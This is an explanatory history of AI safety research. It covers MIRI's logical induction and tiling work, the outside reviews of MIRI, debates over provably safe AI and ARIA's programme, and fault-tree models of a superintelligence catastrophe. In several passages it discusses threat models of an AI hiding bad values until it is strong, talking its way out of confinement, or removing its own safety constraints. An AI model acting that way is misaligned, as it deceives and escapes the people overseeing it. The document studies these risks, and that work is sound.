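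Logical induction, which MIRI's Scott Garrabrant and colleagues presented in 2016, includes an algorithm that gives probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. Like a bookmaker, the algorithm sets a price each day for a ticket on each statement, which pays $1 if the statement is true. It sets the prices so that no reasonably fast program that risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits by trading the tickets.

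For example, suppose the algorithm prices tickets on whether distant digits of π are 7 at 20 cents each. If about one digit in ten is a 7, a trader who keeps selling these tickets gains ten cents per ticket on average. To stop the losses, the algorithm must eventually lower the price to about ten cents, which corresponds to a 10% probability, the sensible estimate for anyone who has not calculated the digit.

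The algorithm also comes to trust its own later prices. Roughly, on the assumption that it will later price a statement above 90 cents, it now prices the statement at 90 cents or more. Löb's theorem rules out complete trust of this kind in proofs but allows this graded version. The guarantees hold only in the long run and do not limit how wrong a price may be on a particular day, so they are not enough for an AI whose first serious mistake could be unrecoverable. The algorithm is also far too slow for practical use.

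By 2016 MIRI was therefore spending much of its effort on probabilities. Four of the five recent results it considered its best concerned "logical uncertainty", the problem that logical induction addresses. But these probabilities measure how strongly a reasoner should believe a mathematical statement, so a safety engineer could not use them in a probabilistic risk assessment as they would use a valve's failure rate.

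### When a proof makes itself true

Löb's theorem causes trouble in decision theory even without a successor. Suppose a program can take $5 or $10. It first looks for a proof of the sentence "If I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing." If it finds one, it takes the $5.

The sentence is false for any sensible program. But suppose this program finds a proof of it. The program then takes the $5 and gets $5, so the first half is true. The second half is also true, because the program never takes the $10, and in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true. The sentence is therefore true if it is provable. The program's proof system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem the sentence is provable. The program finds the proof and takes the $5 instead of the $10.

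The same theorem can help two programs cooperate. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Andrew Critch studied DupocBot, a program that can read its opponent's code. It searches for a proof of at most a fixed length k that the opponent will cooperate, and it cooperates only if it finds one.

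When DupocBot plays against its own copy, each program cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. If a short enough proof of cooperation exists, both programs find it and cooperate, so the claim that they cooperate is again true if it is provable. Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length then implies that both programs cooperate for every sufficiently large k. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) sets out the proof.

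These puzzles explain why MIRI thought decision theory mattered for safety. The $5 program has no bug in the usual sense, since it follows its rule and its proof is valid. Its designer mistakenly treated "if I take the $10" as an ordinary logical "if", when a chooser needs to know what would happen if it chose differently. A test could reveal the $5 loss, but understanding its cause would require decision theory.

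### An argument about toy models

Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student who had worked on both AI and program verification, doubted in 2013 that the obstacle would matter in practice. He pointed out that an AI can choose which changes to make, so it can limit itself to changes that are easy to verify. It could sort all possible situations into a finite number of classes and record which class might lead to which, including any transition it couldn't rule out. With 1,000 classes, there are at most a million transitions to check. If no chain of transitions leads to an accident, the change is safe. He noted that such methods had worked extremely well on fairly complex systems.

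Fallenstein answered that they work for a program whose code the verifier can examine. But the millionth version of an AI would be built by the 999,999th, which might use principles that nobody today understands. The only argument anyone could give now for its safety is that every version, starting with the first, builds only safe versions. The first AI would need to be able to use that argument too, but Löb's theorem gets in the way.

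An AI could pass down one simple checker unchanged. This avoids the obstacle because a strong system can prove that a weak enough checker makes no mistakes. But every later version could then make only changes that the first checker could handle. Whether that is too restrictive depends on how much an AI would gain from better ways of checking, which neither of them could measure.

Steinhardt's deeper complaint was that the case for studying Löb's theorem was very abstract, and that MIRI should have tested it against concrete examples. The examples he knew from his own field counted against it. Fallenstein conceded that no one could write down a real self-improving AI that ran into the obstacle, because no one could write down any real self-improving AI. Precise toy models, together with an informal picture of such an AI, were the closest substitute.

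Earlier in the exchange, Fallenstein had asked Steinhardt to imagine a copy of his own mind in a computer, editing itself billions of times while trying to keep its values. Fallenstein expected the copy either to fail or to stop early, because careful human thought could not make it sure enough of each edit. This repeats the compounding argument and depends on the same assumptions. Steinhardt thought a more human-like kind of reasoning might exist that was safe enough for self-modification and not subject to Löb's theorem. Fallenstein thought this possible but unlikely, and wondered how anyone would find it.

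A LessWrong commenter objected more bluntly that people can build a window shade, and know what they are getting, without knowing how it blocks light. The comparison is weak because nobody can see whether an AI will keep its goals the way they can see whether a room is dark. But it shows that understanding matters most for properties that people cannot observe directly.

### The outside reviews

In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work, tried to assess the quality of MIRI's research. MIRI submitted the five results from the previous 18 months it considered most noteworthy. Four technical advisers, including Christiano and Steinhardt, and eight outside reviewers, seven computer science professors and a graduate student, reviewed the four results that existed in writing. Daniel Dewey, who worked for Open Philanthropy, spent about 100 hours trying to understand the research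 agenda.

Most reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The exception was Fallenstein and Kumar's work on HOL, which its outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have done. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student might produce without supervision in one to three years. It gave MIRI $500,000 and decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years.

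MIRI had predicted that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made real progress, because they lacked the time for long discussions. If MIRI was right, the poor reviews are weak evidence about the quality of the research, but outsiders also had no quick way to tell good work in this field from bad. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that few people were clearly qualified to judge. Christiano was the most optimistic of the advisers. He had thought about these questions for longer than the others and had collaborated with MIRI on some of its earlier work.

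The advisers agreed strongly that the research was especially unlikely to help if people built transformative AI within 20 years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Ten of those years have passed, and developers build today's leading systems this way.

Dewey, who by then led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, published his own assessment in 2017. It examined what MIRI called "highly reliable agent design", which covered reflection, logical uncertainty and decision theory. He accepted much of MIRI's starting point, including that advanced AI might reach a point where people could no longer intervene, and that some plausible design mistakes would then be catastrophic. He also agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory.

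Dewey doubted that better theories of the same type would apply to real systems. MIRI wanted axioms that completely describe how an agent should reason, but he had found no case where such a description had helped anyone design or repair an AI. One such description is AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. Two accomplished researchers told him that AIXI had inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI hoped for.

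Dewey thought a mature version of the theory had about a 20 per cent chance of significantly helping people build safe AI if researchers did little other safety work, and about a 10 per cent chance once he allowed for other approaches. He favoured training AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve, and he thought MIRI's theory would add little if that succeeded. This may have been his main disagreement with MIRI. As he understood them, its researchers thought other work was very unlikely to make up for a lack of progress on theirs.

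He also counted it as evidence against the theory that few AI researchers had taken it up. He was careful about this point because few professional philosophers had taken up MIRI's work in philosophical decision theory either, and he believed that work was a significant advance. He attributed the philosophers' neglect to social dynamics and poor communication, but he thought this explanation was less likely for the AI researchers because they had shown much more interest in other problems that MIRI had proposed.

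A 10 per cent chance of helping to prevent a catastrophe can still be worth funding. In *Machine Intelligence Research Institute General Support 2017* (2017), Open Philanthropy announced a further $3.75 million over three years and noted the earlier doubts about MIRI's approach.

### Theorems instead of hazards

MIRI's programme produced theorems about ideal agents, such as the theorem that an agent with certain axioms can approve a copy of itself. These theorems do not show which accidents a real AI is likely to have. An engineer responsible for a pressure vessel can show a regulator a list of hazards, the barriers against each, and an estimate of how often those barriers fail, but the programme produced nothing comparable for AI.

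This was partly deliberate. The version of MIRI's case that Dewey found most compelling was that designers who lack a satisfactory account of reasoning will make many mistakes they cannot foresee, and that basic science is the best protection against them. This argument did not depend on any particular way an AI might fail. A PRA leaves out unforeseen accidents, so the theory was aimed at a real gap in the engineer's method. Dewey granted that basic science can support very reliable engineering by providing a language for stating guarantees and helping engineers design better tests.

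An engineer who adds a second relief valve to a pressure vessel can estimate how much safer the vessel has become, though the estimate may be too optimistic because one cause can make both valves fail. Nobody could estimate even roughly how much a theorem about tiling agents reduced the risk from AI, so donors had to rely on the judgement of a few specialists, who disagreed.

### Tiling research since 2025

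A few people still work on the problem. In *Working through a small tiling result*, Payor (2025) suggested that basic tiling seems to work if the agent proves that safety proofs will exist in the future instead of proving safety directly. In the pressure-vessel example, the AI would prove only that its successor will have a safety proof for every valve it moves, which it can do within S. An engineer who trusts S can then conclude that the moves are safe. The AI still cannot draw that conclusion itself, so trust in S has to come from outside the AI. Payor noted that someone had proposed the idea 13 years earlier.

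Abram Demski, who co-authored a paper in the 2016 review, uses tiling as a test of theories. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he counts an agent design as a failure if the agent would choose to turn itself into something with a different design. The test rules out most existing decision theories. It also has a practical motive, since an AI that would remove its own safety constraints fails it. Demski thought the approach had a long way to go before it yielded any "non-obvious" advice.

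In the spring of 2025, he ran a project on tiling at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. He asked participants for ten hours a week and, according to *Seeking Collaborators*, was not being funded for the project.

Researchers who study self-improving language models know about the older work. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) cites Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft, among many papers on agents that improve their own skills, prompts or code. Moser and colleagues, who published machine-checked versions of their main theorems, also mention the Löbian obstacle. These references are not evidence that anyone uses a tiling theorem to decide whether to accept an update.

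Recent theoretical work has returned to the problem of small errors. In 2025, Demski and two collaborators proved a tiling theorem for an agent that knows exactly which choice its future self will consider best. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* examines what happens if this knowledge is slightly wrong. The error carries over into the result without growing, so an agent that misjudges its future choices by a small amount may prefer to modify itself by at most that amount. Tiling can succeed in the end only if the error shrinks towards zero as the agent learns, which the analysis does not guarantee.

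## What was claimed for proofs, from 2010 to 2026

A theorem about ideal agents does not guarantee that a real AI will be safe, but many people thought the Singularity Institute had offered such a guarantee or was demanding one from everyone else. One of them was Ben Goertzel, who led the OpenCog project. He knew the institute well, since it had helped fund OpenCog in 2008 and he had for a time held the title of its director of research.

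### "Provably non-dangerous"

In October 2010 Goertzel criticised what he called the institute's "Scary Idea" in an essay that the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) also published. The idea was that anyone who built an advanced AGI without a design for "provably non-dangerous AGI" would very probably end the human race. He had found no clear argument for it in print, so he pieced one together. In his reconstruction, a mind picked at random would probably not be friendly, human values are fragile, and an AGI might improve itself explosively, so only a provably Friendly design would turn out well. He found the first step reasonably plausible and doubted the rest.

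Goertzel also asked what "provably" meant. A proof applies to the real world only under assumptions, so somebody has to judge whether those assumptions are reasonable. He wondered whether the judge would be most scientists or the institute itself.

He doubted that anyone could build such an AGI. One of his reasons was that a revision of physics might invalidate the proof. This is a weak objection, since a new theory would still have to agree with the old one about how ordinary computer chips behave. His stronger objection was that even if a theorem guaranteed that an AGI would pursue a goal G, nobody knew how to turn "safety" or "Friendliness" into a precise G. He also thought that an intelligent system with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He had sketched a design, GOLEM, that might allow a proof, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

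Goertzel preferred to build early AGIs such as "artificial toddlers", study how they behaved, and develop a theory from the results. He considered delay dangerous too, because advanced AGI could cure diseases.

Some of the institute's supporters demanded certainty. When Goertzel wrote about his own AGI project, one commenter compared going ahead while "not 100% sure that it's safe" to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel thought this person probably had no direct connection with the institute, but others sent him similar messages. When LessWrong discussed his essay, one participant replied that he had misunderstood Yudkowsky, who wanted the AI to prove to itself that each rewrite of itself would preserve its values, a narrower demand than requiring the designers to prove that the AI is harmless.

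### What a security proof leaves open

In October 2013 MIRI explained its position by comparison with cryptography. In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin had published a cipher in which the recipient picks two large secret primes and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a number, the sender squares it and keeps the remainder after dividing by n. To decrypt it, the recipient uses the primes to find a square root. Rabin proved that anyone with an efficient way to decrypt messages without the primes could also factor n, and nobody knows a fast way to factor n when it is large.

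For example, let n be 77, which is 7 × 11. The square of 10 is 100, which leaves a remainder of 23 when divided by 77. The square of 32 is 1,024, which also leaves 23. The difference between 32 and 10 is 22, which shares the factor 11 with 77. So if someone squares 10, applies any root-finding method to the remainder 23, and gets 32, they can factor n. About half the time the method returns a root that doesn't help, and they try another number.

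People called such ciphers "provably secure", but the proof covers only some kinds of attack and assumes that factoring is hard, which nobody has proved. Ron Rivest, another cryptographer, soon pointed out that an attacker who could trick the owner into decrypting a chosen message could break the cipher much more easily. In the example, the attacker sends 23 to the owner, and if the answer is 32, the attacker can work out the secret primes. The reasoning behind the security proof also shows how to break the cipher. Other attackers have exploited error messages or measured a computer's power consumption while it ran the cipher.

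The proof itself can also be wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a four-page proof of a key security theorem. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break. The proof contained an error that had gone unnoticed.

MIRI concluded that nobody could be certain a formal definition of "friendliness" included everything people care about, or that the proof was free of errors. It thought the definition would be much harder to write for an AI than for a cipher, because defining friendliness requires a lot of philosophy. MIRI thereby largely conceded Goertzel's point about goals.

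But MIRI then summed up its message in a slogan that a design proved correct "might work", and one not proved correct "definitely won't work". The cryptographic examples support only the first half, because they show that proof is not enough, not that every unproved design must fail. The second half needs a separate argument, such as Yudkowsky's about a billion self-modifications. MIRI itself called proofs a useful complement to testing, and did not expect to have to verify a whole AGI, since verifying the top layer of control might be enough.

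### Denials and recollections

In the same post, MIRI noted that people often accused Yudkowsky of advocating "provably friendly" AI, but that it could find no example of him using the phrase. In October 2014, MIRI added a note containing several passages a reader had sent in. In an October 2008 post, Yudkowsky had written of "provably correct Friendly AI" without explaining the term. In December 2008, he described a mind capable of "provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modifications". He called this the only way he could see to aim precisely enough to create a Friendly AI.

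The clearest of these passages support MIRI's view that he wanted proofs about the AI's internal workings and had not promised proofs about its behaviour in the physical world. But in 2008 he treated proof as a requirement, because he saw no other way.

In a LessWrong discussion around 2014, someone speaking for MIRI wrote that "as far as I can tell, we've never claimed" to be working on provably Friendly AI. This person said MIRI studied logic and proof because they let researchers build simple models of new problems, while testing and probabilistic failure analysis required more knowledge of the eventual system than anyone had. One critic was suspicious of this explanation and remembered the original reason being that nobody could confine or test a self-improving AI, so it had to be provably right on the first try. Another participant could find no statement from MIRI saying this. The person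 speaking for MIRI answered that it wanted "a sufficient guarantee" before a point of no return, but never expected a definite proof that an AI would stay friendly.

The two reasons are compatible, and Yudkowsky gave versions of both. The lack of knowledge about AGI is a good reason not to attempt a probabilistic risk assessment, but it doesn't show that a proof about a simple model will hold for the real system.

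Some people who followed the early work remember a stronger claim. One LessWrong member, citing an archived institute page from about 2006, recalled a plan in which a small team would work out the mathematics of self-improvement and write human values into the first AI. The team might not understand later versions, but it would know "with the certainty of mathematical proof" that their goals were still good. This account is second-hand and goes further than Yudkowsky's 2005 message, in which he accepted about 10 per cent doubt over whether the invariant matched what the programmers intended.

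In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, in June 2022, Yudkowsky said he was not asking for "provable" alignment. He set a loose target, a less than 50 per cent chance of AI killing more than a billion people. He thought anyone who achieved that could probably reduce the risk below 5 per cent with slightly more effort, because nearly all the difficulty lay in making it less than certain that everyone would die.

In 2013 he had already asked only for a failure probability below 1, so this risk target was not a sudden retreat. His view of what evidence was needed changed more. In 2008 he could see only one way to build a Friendly AI, and it required proof. By 2022 he no longer cared what method people used, as long as they had "justifiable cause to believe" that the AI would not kill everyone. MIRI kept the disclaimer about "provable" alignment when it rewrote the essay.

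### Machines that demand a proof

A year later, two researchers outside MIRI made a stronger claim for proof than MIRI had. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) called it "the only path to controllable AGI". Max Tegmark is a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro had been developing a similar approach since 2013.

They relied on proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. A program comes with a proof that running it will satisfy a specification, and the computer checks the proof before running the program. Checking a proof is easy even when finding it is very hard, and the checker for one large collection of mathematics is only 300 lines of code. People could therefore let an untrusted AI write both the program and the proof, as long as it did not write the checker.

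Tegmark and Omohundro wanted to build such checks into hardware. If terrorists tried to use AI to make and release a virus, the AI that designs molecules would reject any design without a proof that it is safe for humans. The chips in the data centre would not run an uncertified AI, and the DNA synthesiser and the drones meant to spread the virus would each require their own proof. Tegmark and Omohundro named Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* as a guide to this kind of system-wide design.

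This is defence in depth with proofs as barriers. But the barriers would share some weaknesses, so more than one could fail at once if an attacker found a way to tamper with the secure hardware, or if several specifications relied on the same mistaken model of biology.

They thought neural networks looked too messy to verify, so they expected AI to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code that could be verified. They worried that a network might have to be an AGI before it could do this for itself, so they also proposed that a second AI examine it from outside.

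Tegmark and Omohundro's argument that nothing but proof will work starts from Gödel's completeness theorem. Under the theorem, any statement that is true in every situation that fits a set of axioms can be derived from those axioms. Computers have a finite number of states, so Tegmark and Omohundro inferred that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a powerful AGI might find.

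This is correct for a computer considered alone. Someone could in principle list every state the machine can reach, and if none is unsafe, the list is a proof. But one kilobyte of memory has about 10²⁴⁶⁶ possible states, so a proof may exist and still be too long for anyone to find, and a violation may be equally hard to find.

The inference is weaker for a system that includes people and physical equipment. If the axioms leave open whether a guard takes bribes, there is no proof that the system is safe, even though the actual guard may be honest. A missing proof shows that the stated assumptions allow a failure, which an engineer would want to know, but it doesn't show that the failure can really happen.

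Even this paper did not require certainty about everything. One problem it set for other researchers was to prove that a randomized program's bad outcomes "have probabilities below specified limits".

### A guarantee that contains a probability

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) made such limits part of its definition of a guarantee. Its 17 authors included Tegmark, Omohundro, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The paper's approach combines a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, with a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then establishes that, according to the model, the AI meets the specification.

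Suppose an AI controls the relief valve on a pressure vessel. In an invented world model, the chance that the pressure climbs too high in any given hour is at most one in 1,000, and the chance that the valve then sticks is at most one in 10,000. The specification requires the chance of a burst to be at most one in 1,000 per year. The verifier proves from the AI's code that the AI orders the valve to open whenever the pressure is too high. A burst then requires both high pressure and a stuck valve, and the chance of both is at most one in ten million per hour. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, this adds up to at most 0.00088, so the AI meets the specification.

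This calculation combines the two traditions by taking the failure rates from records and tests, as in a PRA, and the claim about the AI from a proof. The result is an upper limit, unlike the Reactor Safety Study's best estimate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years. But it holds only if the numbers in the model are also upper limits. For example, the figure of one in 10,000 has to allow for any residue that both raises the pressure and clogs the valve.

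Dalrymple and colleagues ranked verifiers from level 0 to level 10, with ordinary testing near the bottom. A level 9 verifier gives an upper limit on the probability of failure that is guaranteed to hold if the world model is right. A traditional proof of safety is the special case where that limit is zero. Level 10 adds Kornai's condition that people can read and check the proof themselves. Like Yudkowsky, Dalrymple and colleagues thought a machine-checked proof was good enough, because people need to understand only the checker.

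They also borrowed from safety engineering. They described fault trees as a kind of deduction with probabilities, and suggested that society could set limits on how often accidents of each size may happen, as Farmer had proposed for reactors.

They accepted that tests provide evidence, but thought it too weak for the most capable systems. In their example, if a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. By the formula used for aircraft software, confidence in that claim is only about 63 per cent. They added that the claim might stop being true if people began to drive more aggressively around such cars.

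Their guarantee depends just as much on the world model. In a footnote, they considered a model that is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps. An AI proved safe in the model is then safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Yudkowsky's argument about self-modification uses the same formula, which here applies to what the designers know. If the vessel's model has a one-in-a-million chance of being wrong in each hour, this adds a risk of up to 0.9 per cent a year, about ten times the limit calculated from the model itself.

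Their examples also differ in how hard they are to specify. An AI that translates a program into another programming language must produce one that behaves the same way as the original, which is a fairly precise requirement. A household robot must ensure that "no harm comes to humans", and a medical AI must recommend effective treatment. These two requirements are too vague for a verifier to use as written. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledged that harm is hard to define, but pointed out that most other approaches to AI safety also need some formal statement of what the AI should do.

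### How much of the world to model

In 2024 Andrew Dickson argued on LessWrong that the modelling such proofs require is often impossible. He wrote that proving an arbitrary piece of DNA safe would require simulating entire human bodies, each with an estimated 36 trillion cells, and running the simulations for years.

This is a serious problem for Tegmark and Omohundro's proposed AI that would design only molecules "provably safe for humans". One commenter thought the criticism was uncharitable, but somewhat reasonable for Tegmark and Omohundro's more extreme claims. They objected that it ignored narrower proposals, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. To prove this, an engineer would need to model the synthesiser and specify the forbidden sequences, but would not need to simulate human bodies. The machine might still make a dangerous virus that nobody had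 thought to forbid.

Omohundro replied that readers had the implication backwards. He claimed that if a system guarantees a property, a proof exists, and that writing it down has many benefits where this is practical. He did not claim that formal methods could secure any property people might want. He also pointed to cyberattacks and faulty aircraft, where engineers often know the right design rules but fail to follow them. Proofs that a system follows such rules would be useful, but this is a more modest claim than calling provable safety "the only path".

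Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They argued that the most worrying AIs are those that can reliably carry out complicated plans, and that if an AI can predict the world well enough to do so, good enough models must be possible. But an AI needs to predict the results of only one plan to do harm, whereas the verifier has to cover everything the AI might do.

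They proposed to handle human unpredictability by listing a range of possible behaviours and requiring the AI to be safe for all of them. This avoids having to predict people exactly, but the range is hard to choose. No moving car can be proved safe if pedestrians in the model can do anything, but if the model leaves out a pedestrian who suddenly runs into the road, the proof does not cover that accident.

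### Programs that no checker can judge

A more fundamental objection comes from the theory of computation. Gumbau Mezquita's 2026 preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, starts from Rice's theorem of 1953. Under this theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever open a certain valve. If one could, someone could give it a program that performs a calculation without touching the valve, then opens the valve if the calculation ends. The checker's answer would show whether the calculation ever ends, which Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can determine for every calculation.

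Real computers are finite, and Gumbau Mezquita accepts that one fixed machine can in principle be checked, though this might take impossibly long. He argues that a self-modifying AI needs a guarantee for whatever finite machine it becomes next, and that a 1950 theorem by Boris Trakhtenbrot rules out a general procedure for providing such guarantees. Nor can any algorithm always tell whether a safe system will remain safe after its next change. He concludes that a system can have a lasting certificate of safety only if its behaviour has stopped changing, which means it is no longer general. Having a second AGI supervise the first would not solve the problem, because the second would need a certificate too.

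The theorems are well established, but they apply to a checker that must judge every program correctly. Proof-carrying code and proof-based gates for self-updates avoid this problem by rejecting anything that comes without a proof. Gumbau Mezquita acknowledges such methods but says they sacrifice generality, speed or exactness.

His conclusion that a certified system must stop changing seems too strong. A program could keep learning new chess openings while a fixed, verified filter blocks every command it sends to the valve. Its behaviour would change, but the guarantee about the valve would still hold. The program could still learn a great deal, although he could correctly reply that the filter limits what it can become. For an AGI, the difficulty is finding a filter that prevents every serious harm, which is a problem of specification.

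### ARIA's programme

ARIA, the British research agency, has tried to put this approach into practice. Its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. He wanted to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in industry under mathematical guarantees, and hoped this would persuade people to deploy powerful AI only behind verifiable "gatekeepers".

ARIA has since given up part of this plan. Nora Ammann, the programme's new director, explained in its revised thesis of May 2026 (Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*) that AI had advanced faster than expected and that an early international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. ARIA moved £18 million from training specialised AI models to building tools for mathematical modelling and proof. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* adds that the pace of progress had disproved the hypothesis that dangerous AI might not become openly available.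 A gatekeeper offers little protection if people can get a similar AI without one.

The programme now aims to let large groups of AI agents write software and prove it correct, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA is funding eight projects in this area, whose goals range from containing AI agents to protecting code on millions of Android devices. Ammann cited an American defence programme in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. But larger programs have taken far more effort to prove correct, and she hopes AI can change this.

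The revised thesis still combines proof with ideas from risk assessment. A specification can set an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. While a system runs, monitors would check whether the world still matches the model, which Ammann calls "defense-in-depth". She also expects trust to depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions as AI does more of the proving, so people will need to audit those carefully.

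In August 2026 ARIA moved the programme from Mathematics for Safe AI, the research area Dalrymple had defined, to a broader one called Trust Everything, Everywhere. According to a note ARIA added to Dalrymple's 2023 outline, the original remit continues in full and the move affected no active funding. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. ARIA's *Trust Everything, Everywhere* lists funding in the programme as still open, and Ammann expects the programme to finish at the end of 2027.

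## Fault trees for superintelligence

While MIRI worked on theorems about ideal agents, Anthony Barrett and Seth Baum, risk analysts at the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, applied the nuclear engineers' method to the same danger. They had already used fault trees to study how the United States and Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for an AI that improves itself until it far surpasses humans and then causes a global catastrophe. They thought this danger was new in some respects, especially because people could lose control to the machine, but that established methods could still be useful. Yudkowsky, Soares and Dewey were among those who commented on a draft.

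### From the catastrophe down

The top event is the catastrophe, and it requires two things. The AI must gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for enough power to dominate the world, and it must use that power unsafely. Each of these depends on three conditions, which makes six:

1. An AI can in principle become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. Somebody builds a "seed" AI that is able to start the process.
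3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to give the AI safe goals.
5. The AI does not develop safe goals by itself.
6. Nobody deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

All six conditions must hold for the catastrophe to happen, so preventing any one prevents it. In Yudkowsky's first-try argument, the last four are close to certain. Someone who finds him too pessimistic can use the tree to say which condition they doubt.

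Barrett and Baum then divided several conditions further. A seed AI might have a new design or be a copy of a human brain. Copying a brain requires scanning it, translating the scan into a digital model and running the model, so this route fails if any step proves impossible. Containment includes limits on self-improvement as well as barriers around the finished superintelligence. The limits have to cope with a "hard takeoff", which is too fast for anyone to intervene, or a "soft" one, which leaves people time to act.

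Mathematical proof appears as one branch under the fourth condition. People might prove before launch that the AI's safety measures are correct, train the AI towards safe goals while it grows, or try something else. Because Barrett and Baum count "no attempt" as a failure, all three approaches have to fail for the condition to hold. An approach can also fail because of a mistaken theory (which would include a wrong specification), a faulty implementation, an adversary's interference or some other cause. Each of these five kinds of failure can happen before or during takeoff, which makes 30 boxes at the bottom of this part of the tree. Citing MIRI's 2013 post on proofs, Barrett and Baum wrote that proof might give high confidence but not certainty, so they included it in the tree as a safeguard that can fail.

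They were unsure how some of the boxes fit together. They listed four kinds of measure that designers could build into a seed AI: safe goals, stable goals, openness to correction during takeoff, and anything else. They labelled the connection "AND/OR?" because they didn't know whether one of these would be enough or the AI would need all four. If each measure fails 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then all four fail together less than 1 per cent of the time, but at least one fails 76 per cent of the time. The first figure is the chance that safety fails if one working measure is enough, and the second is the chance if the AI needs all four.

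Their account of containment has a similar ambiguity, which they did not mark. They write that containment fails if either the limits on self-improvement or the later barriers fail. They then explain that the AI gains its advantage if it takes off and nobody contains the result, which requires both safeguards to fail. If each safeguard independently fails half the time, the chance of failure is 75 per cent on the first description and 25 per cent on the second.

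### Where people could intervene

Barrett and Baum marked five kinds of intervention on the tree. Review boards could stop dangerous projects before anyone builds a seed AI, or require the builders to use containment. Funders could encourage safety research, which might affect any of the 30 boxes about goals. Brain-computer interfaces or other enhancements might help people keep up with an AI during a soft takeoff. Once an AI is superintelligent, built-in confinement or other AIs might restrain it.

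An intervention may work better in some cases than in others. A review board might easily stop a large, dedicated project but have little influence over an AI that emerges from the Internet, and it could overlook a secret project. Barrett and Baum therefore drew a separate arrow to each box, so that an analyst could later estimate the size of each effect separately.

They supplied no probabilities and treated each condition as either true or false, because they considered many of the values highly uncertain and thought that estimating them rigorously would take much more research.

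### Putting numbers on a disagreement

A year later, *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) quantified three of the six conditions. It used a published disagreement between Bostrom and Goertzel, the OpenCog leader who had criticised the Singularity Institute's "Scary Idea".

Bostrom warned that an AI might behave well while it was weak and turn on people once it was strong. Goertzel thought that an AI less intelligent than its makers would find lying too hard to sustain and would reveal its bad values in time for people to contain it. Bostrom also thought human values were very hard to give to a machine, while Goertzel thought they were only harder than most things a machine learns. Bostrom expected an AI to protect whatever goals it had, as Gandhi would protect his. Goertzel suggested that highly intelligent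 minds might converge on shared values, which people might or might not like.

| Condition | Probability on Bostrom's view | Probability on Goertzel's view | Weight given to Bostrom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| The AI does not develop safe goals | 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Multiplying the three probabilities gives a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe on Bostrom's view and 10 per cent on Goertzel's. Baum and colleagues weighted Bostrom's side of each disagreement by how plausible they found it and gave the remaining weight to Goertzel's. Combining the views this way gives about 25 per cent.

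Baum and colleagues based these numbers on their own reading of Bostrom and Goertzel. They put little effort into the estimates, which they made mainly to illustrate the method, and said that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. For convenience, they set the probabilities of the other three conditions to 1, although they thought it far from certain that anyone would build a seed AI. They also conceded that using other people's views could change the resulting probability to almost any value between 0 and 1.

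The breakdown still shows where the fivefold difference comes from. Moving from Goertzel's view to Bostrom's multiplies the risk by 2.25 for the goals people give the AI, by 1.9 for the goals it develops, and by 1.2 for containment. Containment has the smallest effect partly because Baum and colleagues assumed that disagreement about it would change the probability by only 0.1.

Multiplying the three probabilities also assumes that the failures are independent, or that each probability is conditional on the failures before it. An AI that is good at deception might both mislead the people training it and talk its way out of confinement. With the probabilities for Goertzel's view, the chance of catastrophe would be 40 per cent instead of 10 if the three failures overlapped as much as possible.

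Baum and colleagues used the tree to examine confinement, the "boxing" that Gwern and Yudkowsky had argued about, and described how it might weaken another safeguard. An AI cut off from people may be less likely to escape, but it may also have less chance to learn what people value. With Goertzel's numbers, if confinement halved the chance of containment failure to 0.25 but doubled the chance of unsafe goals to 0.8, the total risk would still be 10 per cent. They suggested that giving the confined AI a large record of human decisions might reduce this drawback.

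### A tree with invented numbers

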